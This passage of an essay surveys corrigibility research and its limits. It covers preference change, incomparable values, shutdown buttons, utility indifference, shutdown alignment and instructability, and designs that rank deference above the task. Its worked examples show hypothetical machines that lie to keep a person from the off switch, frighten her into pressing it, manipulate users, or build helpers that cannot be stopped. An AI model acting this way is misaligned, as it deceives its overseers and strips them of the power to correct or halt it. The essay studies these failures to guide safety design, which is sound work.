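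Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same rewards can support opposite judgements. If piano lessons replace conspiracy theories, Bob is a boy who hates practising at first and is later grateful that somebody made him do it. The rewards are identical in the two cases, so a machine can't use them to tell good influence from bad. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it. But those people rely on a sense of which changes are legitimate, and a designer would have to give the machine something similar.

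Some changes in preference are easier to handle. If Harriet tries olives and finds she likes them, a designer can say that she has learned about a taste she already had, and have the machine aim at what she would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't cover people who deliberately change their values or adapt to oppressive conditions, since their later preferences aren't better informed than their earlier ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system. If a machine's only measure of success is whether it satisfies expressed preferences, it then can't distinguish respecting people from shaping what they want.

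Russell accepts that this problem is unsolved. He writes that we have to find ways to prevent machines from satisfying people's preferences by changing those preferences to fit the status quo. Banning this would probably be a good idea, but a designer would have to impose the ban, because it would not follow from Bob's later preferences.

### When there is no ranking to find

All these difficulties assume that each person has a complete set of preferences at any given time, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other without regarding them as equally good.

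No single scale can represent this. Let $A$ be emigrating, $B$ staying, and $A^+$ emigrating with a slightly higher salary. She prefers $A^+$ to $A$, but the extra money doesn't settle whether to leave, so she has no preference between $A$ and $B$ or between $A^+$ and $B$. If a utility function treats the lack of a preference as a tie, then

$$u(A) = u(B) = u(A^+),$$

which contradicts $u(A^+) > u(A)$. If it doesn't treat it as a tie, it invents a preference that she doesn't have.

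A standard assistance-game machine would do one or the other. It assumes her choices come from a reward function, so if she keeps hesitating, it will infer that the options are nearly equal. A small rise in salary could then be enough for it to recommend leaving. More data would make its estimate more precise, but the quantity it is estimating doesn't exist.

*The Specification Trap* bases a broader objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, there are no correct weights to discover. The essay argues that assuming a utility function, as assistance games do, already implies a claim about what human values are like. This is a fair criticism of the model, but the essay overstates it by saying that Berlin's critique shows the assumption to be false. Others dispute Berlin's position, and a rough ranking can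 be good enough for many purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually trade off their values in narrow matters such as groceries or travel plans, where a reward function works well.

A designer could instead give the machine a separate score for each value and have it discard only the options that are worse on every score. *The Specification Trap* replies that the machine must eventually act, and will then have to apply some hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. It adds that asking about every decision doesn't scale. But few decisions are as hard as whether to emigrate, so a machine could ask about the hard ones and handle routine ones, such as buying groceries, itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something like this. A good assistant would help the would-be emigrant understand her options without trying to work out which is better. The designer would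 still have to teach the machine to recognise a hard choice, since people can also hesitate because they don't care which option they get.

### Whose objective it is

Russell's general answer is that designers don't need to know what people value. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can't always spell out their values, so designers should build machines that serve those values "whatever they are". This is the *de dicto* aim again, and it keeps a designer from deciding that Harriet should have roses. But it doesn't settle what counts as a mistake, how much each person matters, which changes of mind are legitimate or what to do when values can't be compared, and the designer can't leave those questions to Harriet.

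A defender can reply that a rule supplied by designers is still a human objective, because designers are people. They may have consulted many others, and their rule might be wiser than anything Harriet would choose for herself. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that the machine has acquired a purpose that no human gave it, but it is less helpful to Harriet when she disagrees with the rule.

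Suppose she understands Robbie's weights perfectly and thinks he should put her first, and Robbie has nothing more to learn about what she wants. He leaves anyway, because he aims to satisfy everyone's preferences and hers are a tiny part of the total. If she had wanted something different, what counts as success for Robbie would hardly have changed. By the test for an independent aim, his aim is almost entirely independent of hers, although it depends heavily on people's preferences in general.

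Her complaint doesn't change the weights either. Robbie treats it as one more fact about her preferences and weighs it against everyone else's by the rule she is complaining about. If everybody wanted him to follow a different rule, he could maximise the total by behaving as though he followed it. When people disagree, however, he uses the rule he already has to settle whose objection prevails. Only those who can edit the machine can change that rule, which usually means the company that made it.

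Companies and their customers can want different things. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Its creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Few people would say Microsoft should have let the pranksters set Tay's aims, so it isn't always wrong for a machine to follow its makers' rule against its user's wishes.

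Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers should be open about this. They would align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, instead of with its user's preferences. Such an assistant would refuse to help its user harm somebody else, even if it were certain that the user wanted to. People might reasonably prefer it to a machine that did whatever its user wished. But its designers could no longer tell the user that its only objective is to satisfy her preferences.

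## Building in deference that does not rest on the machine's estimate

Harriet might worry less about a machine that follows its designers' rule if she could always switch it off. In an assistance game, she can rely on the switch only while the machine calculates that letting her use it is best for her. Some researchers want to build in deference directly, so that the machine defers to her regardless of what it believes about her preferences.

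### What corrigibility requires

The term for this property is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
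4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other machines.

The first requirement covers edits to the machine's prior as well as shutdown, so a corrigible machine can't be entrenched.

Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about the goal will produce deference. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and who expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine doesn't know what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It is learning, as the programmers intended, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

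They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the switch, because a machine that still gained from misleading people would look for a method that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want a machine with no incentive to resist, rather than "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

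### Making the machine indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues simplify the problem by studying a machine with a shutdown button. The machine acts, its programmers press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. It has a normal utility function that applies if they don't press the button and a shutdown utility function that applies if they do. The difficulty is choosing how large to make the reward for shutting down.

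Suppose a gardening machine can describe its plans to Harriet honestly, soothe her with a false story or frighten her on purpose. Either deception costs 1 in lost gardening. The last three columns give the machine's expected total for three sizes of shutdown reward:

| First move | Value if she doesn't press | Chance that she presses | Reward of 5 | Reward of 10 | Reward of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
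| Be honest | 10 | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Soothe her | 9 | 10% | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Frighten her | 9 | 90% | 5.4 | 9.9 | 11.7 |

The machine lies to keep Harriet away from the button when the reward is 5, and frightens her into pressing it when the reward is 12. Soares and colleagues warn that such a machine might do deliberate harm to get itself switched off. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, thinks this danger is less serious and defends machines whose goal is to be shut down, which would switch themselves off if they found a way to escape human control.

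A reward of 10 makes honesty the best move because it matches what the machine could get by continuing. If a drought halved the value of the garden, the two would no longer match. A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Armstrong (2010) introduces the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, and Armstrong wanted to remove that reason.

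Let $N$ be the value the machine expects if nobody presses the button, $S$ the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does, and $q$ the probability of a press. All three can depend on its first move. The designer adds $N - S$ to the machine's utility after a press, so the expected total is

$$(1-q)N + q(S + N - S) = N.$$

The machine's payoff no longer depends on the probability $q$, so it has no reason to give up any payoff to change $q$. Honesty is again the best move, with a payoff of 10 against 9.

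The same equation explains why the method fell short. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that the machine plans its first move as if nobody will ever press the button. If the button needs a new battery, the machine won't spend anything to replace it. If it can garden faster by building helpers that have no off switch, it builds them. Indifference alone doesn't make the machine want to keep the switch working, which Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists among the aims of the research.

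The method also does not prevent manipulation that raises $N$ in itself. If the soothing story saved the machine an hour of explanation, $N$ would be higher with the story, and the machine would tell it. In an example by Carey and Everitt, an indifferent machine manipulates its operator, who then sometimes fails to order a shutdown that she needs. She gets −1/4 on average, whereas shutting down would have given her 0.

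A later version, causal indifference, makes the machine plan for both a press and no press while ignoring its own influence on which one happens. The machine then stays ready to shut down and avoids building helpers that can't be stopped. But it still has no incentive to keep Harriet properly informed, and causal indifference also fails in the manipulation example.

### Stopping when it should

Carey and Everitt define two standards for a machine that faces a possible shutdown. The first, shutdown alignment, concerns only whether the machine stops at the right times. Let $I$ be everything Harriet knows when she could give the order, including her own preferences, and let $U_{\text{off}}$ be her utility if the machine shuts down. The machine is shutdown aligned if, for every $I$ that could arise,

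$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid I] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid I] \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{shutdown} \mid I) = 1.$$

The machine always stops if Harriet's information implies that stopping would be better for her, whether or not she gives the order. It may also stop when it doesn't need to.

Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions. Each could easily fail for the gardening machine:

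| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The machine has learned exactly what Harriet values. | She hates the noise of the mower. The machine thinks that she probably doesn't mind, and keeps mowing. |
| Its decision to stop brings about a complete shutdown. | It switches itself off, but two helpers that it built go on digging. |
| Harriet never orders a shutdown when carrying on would be better. | She has often mistaken a harmless rattle for a fault, so the machine ignores her when the fault is real. |
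| The machine knows everything that Harriet has observed. | From upstairs, she sees a child behind the hedge that it is cutting. It can't see the child, and she can't reach the switch in time. |

A machine that met all four conditions could work out what Harriet ought to order and do it without being told. The first condition is also awkward for Russell, who relies on the machine's uncertainty. Another theorem by Carey and Everitt gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned machine must also let the human give accurate instructions and follow them. One of these is that the machine is *uncertain* what she values. Knowing her values therefore helps the machine stop at the right time but removes a reason for it to listen to her. Carey and Everitt say the assumptions of both theorems hold only in restricted circumstances.

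A machine can meet the first standard and still treat people badly. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what he wants, then does the opposite of what he asks. It stops exactly when it should, but if he changed his mind and wanted it to obey him, it would go on inverting his orders.

An assistance-game agent can behave like this too. In another of their examples, a person wants one of three things, and the machine believes that manipulating her will shift her answer to the next item on the list. Manipulation brings some extra value, so the machine manipulates her and corrects for the shift. If it is right about the shift, the average result is above 2/3. If manipulation doesn't change her answer, the result is −2/3. Doing as she says without manipulating her gives 2/3 in either case.

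Their second standard, shutdown instructability, rules this out with three requirements. The machine must be obedient, which means it shuts down whenever it is ordered to. It must ensure that Harriet is vigilant, which means she gives the order whenever her information implies that stopping would be better. And it must be cautious, which means that shutting it down leaves her, on average, with at least a neutral level of utility. Without the last requirement, a machine could make itself so indispensable that she would never dare to stop it.

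Together these guarantee that the machine doesn't harm Harriet on average. If stopping is better, she says so and the machine stops. If it isn't, carrying on is at least as good. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \ge 0.$$

Carey and Everitt propose that a machine should pursue its task only in ways that meet all three requirements. But vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of Harriet's true utility function, which nobody can write down. Designers would have to approximate them, for example by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan in front of her, or by making the machine prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

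### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University tries to secure deference without that utility function. His machine has five separate values, in order of priority:

1. Deference: it proposes its action and waits, rather than acting or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it leaves the off switch as usable as it found it.
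3. Truthfulness: it says only what is true, given the state of the world and what it has observed.
4. Low impact: it avoids changing what it or others could still go on to do.
5. The task: it does the job well.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that a lower value can't outweigh deference. Suppose the weights are 12, 9, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. The deference value is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so waiting gains 2 × 12 = 24. The machine could gain at most 19 by acting at once: 2 × 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task. So it waits, even if it is certain that Harriet will refuse a hotel she would love.

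Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-round game always defers, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has minimal side effects. This holds however error-prone Harriet is and however much more the machine knows, the two conditions under which the original off-switch theorem failed. The result doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of her preferences, because waiting is worth 24 whatever she wants.

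The result is also robust to small mistakes in the learned values or the planning. If the smallest side effect the machine registers has size 0.5, the chance of failure under the weights above is at most 2.4 times a combined measure of those mistakes. For example, a combined error of 0.01 gives at most a 2.4% chance of failure.

The theorem for many rounds needs a much stronger assumption. It requires three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to exceed

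$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible contribution from the task, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight. $B_{\max}$ is always more than four times the fourth weight, since the first three weights are larger. The assumption can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means that $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such a machine values tomorrow at less than a ninth of today. It has little reason to resist shutdown anyway, since it hardly cares about the work it would miss.

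Deference doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible and still harmful on average, for instance if it always asks a careless person who agrees to everything. To show that his design benefits people, he assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them. He called the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version of his paper, but wrote in the version published in February 2026 that it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

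That later version also addresses entrenchment. As part of low impact, the machine can lose points for making its own values more or less likely to change than if it had done nothing. It would then lose points for blocking an engineer who is about to edit the values anyway, but also for helping an engineer who needs its help to install the edit. This gives the machine a reason to tolerate correction but also a reason not to assist it, which is less than Soares and colleagues would prefer.

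### Corrigibility as the only aim

Nayebi's machine keeps its task as a fifth value. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, a 2024 essay series, MIRI researcher Max Harms argues that designers should remove that value too and make corrigibility the machine's only goal. The machine would aim to help its principal, a particular person or group, notice and fix the machine's flaws. It would garden or book hotels because its principal asked it to, not because it valued gardens or holidays.

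Harms's reason is that any second goal gives the machine something to protect from correction. He also hopes that an only roughly corrigible machine would help people find and repair its shortcomings. That hope depends on the first version being close enough to fully corrigible. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of what it means to help Harriet correct it might protect that idea, just as an assistance-game machine protects its prior.

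### A signal that the robot can't miss

Other researchers try to make machines easier to redirect without adding a new aim. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) keep the assistance game and change how the robot interprets people's actions.

Their example is a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply building treats this as the only correct move for A and one of two correct moves for B. The odds in favour of A double, and the probability rises to

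$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top would only have convinced it that she wanted B. If the initial probability of A is below one third, she cannot get shape A whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person has thought about how a simpler robot would interpret her move. Someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because that makes B obvious, so the robot infers that a block at the side means A. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain of A after that one move, unless it had ruled A out from the start.

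Their algorithm computes such signals and checks that each goal has its own signal and that sending it leaves the person no worse off. When both hold, the resulting strategies are optimal for the whole game, and the computation is about as easy as planning for a known goal. They use "corrigible" to mean that a person can redirect the robot with a single action, whatever it believed before. Their model has no off switch. They tested the method by computing results for the two-shape example, without human participants.

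With this method, the robot's deference still depends entirely on its model of the person. The method would help Harriet if the robot had misjudged which of its candidate goals she had, but not if her goal was missing from the list. It could also backfire with a person who wants B and puts her block at the side without thinking about signals, because the robot will confidently add another block there.

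### Fewer objectives or more

An assistance-game agent has one ultimate aim, to satisfy Harriet's preferences. Utility indifference gives the machine two utility functions and a correction term, and Nayebi gives it five values. Harms keeps a single aim but replaces the one in Russell's first principle.

The source of these aims matters more than their number. Suppose Harriet finds questions irritating and sincerely prefers that her machine book hotels without asking. An assistance-game machine could learn this and stop asking, but Nayebi's machine would still ask every time, because waiting counts as success whatever she wants. By the earlier test, Nayebi's machine has an aim independent of her preferences, which its designers gave it on purpose.

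Russell expects a machine with no independent goal to accept correction. These designs do almost the reverse, giving the machine an independent goal so that it will accept correction. The goal isn't selfish, and it is unusually good at keeping the machine from overriding the human. But like the coffee robot, the machine pursues its goal without inferring it from anybody's behaviour.

Defenders of these designs could say that an aim to defer is hardly the machine's own, since Harriet's orders determine what it does. That is partly true. She decides whether the machine books the hotel, but she can't decide that it should stop asking her. The machine also follows her orders when they conflict with her preferences, as when she refuses something she would have enjoyed.

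### Whose order, and whose mistake

Supporters of assistance games object to unconditional obedience for two reasons. It harms people who make mistakes, which is why Russell doesn't want a self-driving car to obey a five-year-old. It also serves whoever gives the orders. A gardening machine that always obeys will dig up Harriet's roses for a spiteful neighbour, unless its designers specify whose orders count and what nobody may order. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests and that designers must sometimes limit users' control. They suggest that democratic control might be better, but warn that it could also produce inappropriate requests.

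Critics can concede both points about orders in general and still defend an unconditional order to stop. The neighbour can do much less damage if he can only switch the machine off. A mistaken shutdown usually means that some gardening goes undone until Harriet restarts the machine, but she could lose the whole garden if it wrongly refuses to shut down. The difference is smaller for a machine that runs an electricity network, because a sudden shutdown could itself be dangerous. This is one reason for requiring caution, since a cautious machine would have to arrange its work so that people could stop it safely.

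The critics' main answer is that a check must work when the rest of the design has failed. Carey's hard-coded shutdown worked because it didn't depend on the reward formula that contained the sign error.

Built-in deference can also fail. Programmers have to define what counts as a shutdown, including for any helpers the machine has built and any work it has passed on to others, which Soares and colleagues admit is difficult. Programmers also have to make sure that the machine doesn't influence the person who gives the order. But neither task requires a complete account of what Harriet wants. An engineer can at least check whether the machine stops when Harriet tells it to, even if nobody knows what kind of garden she would like.
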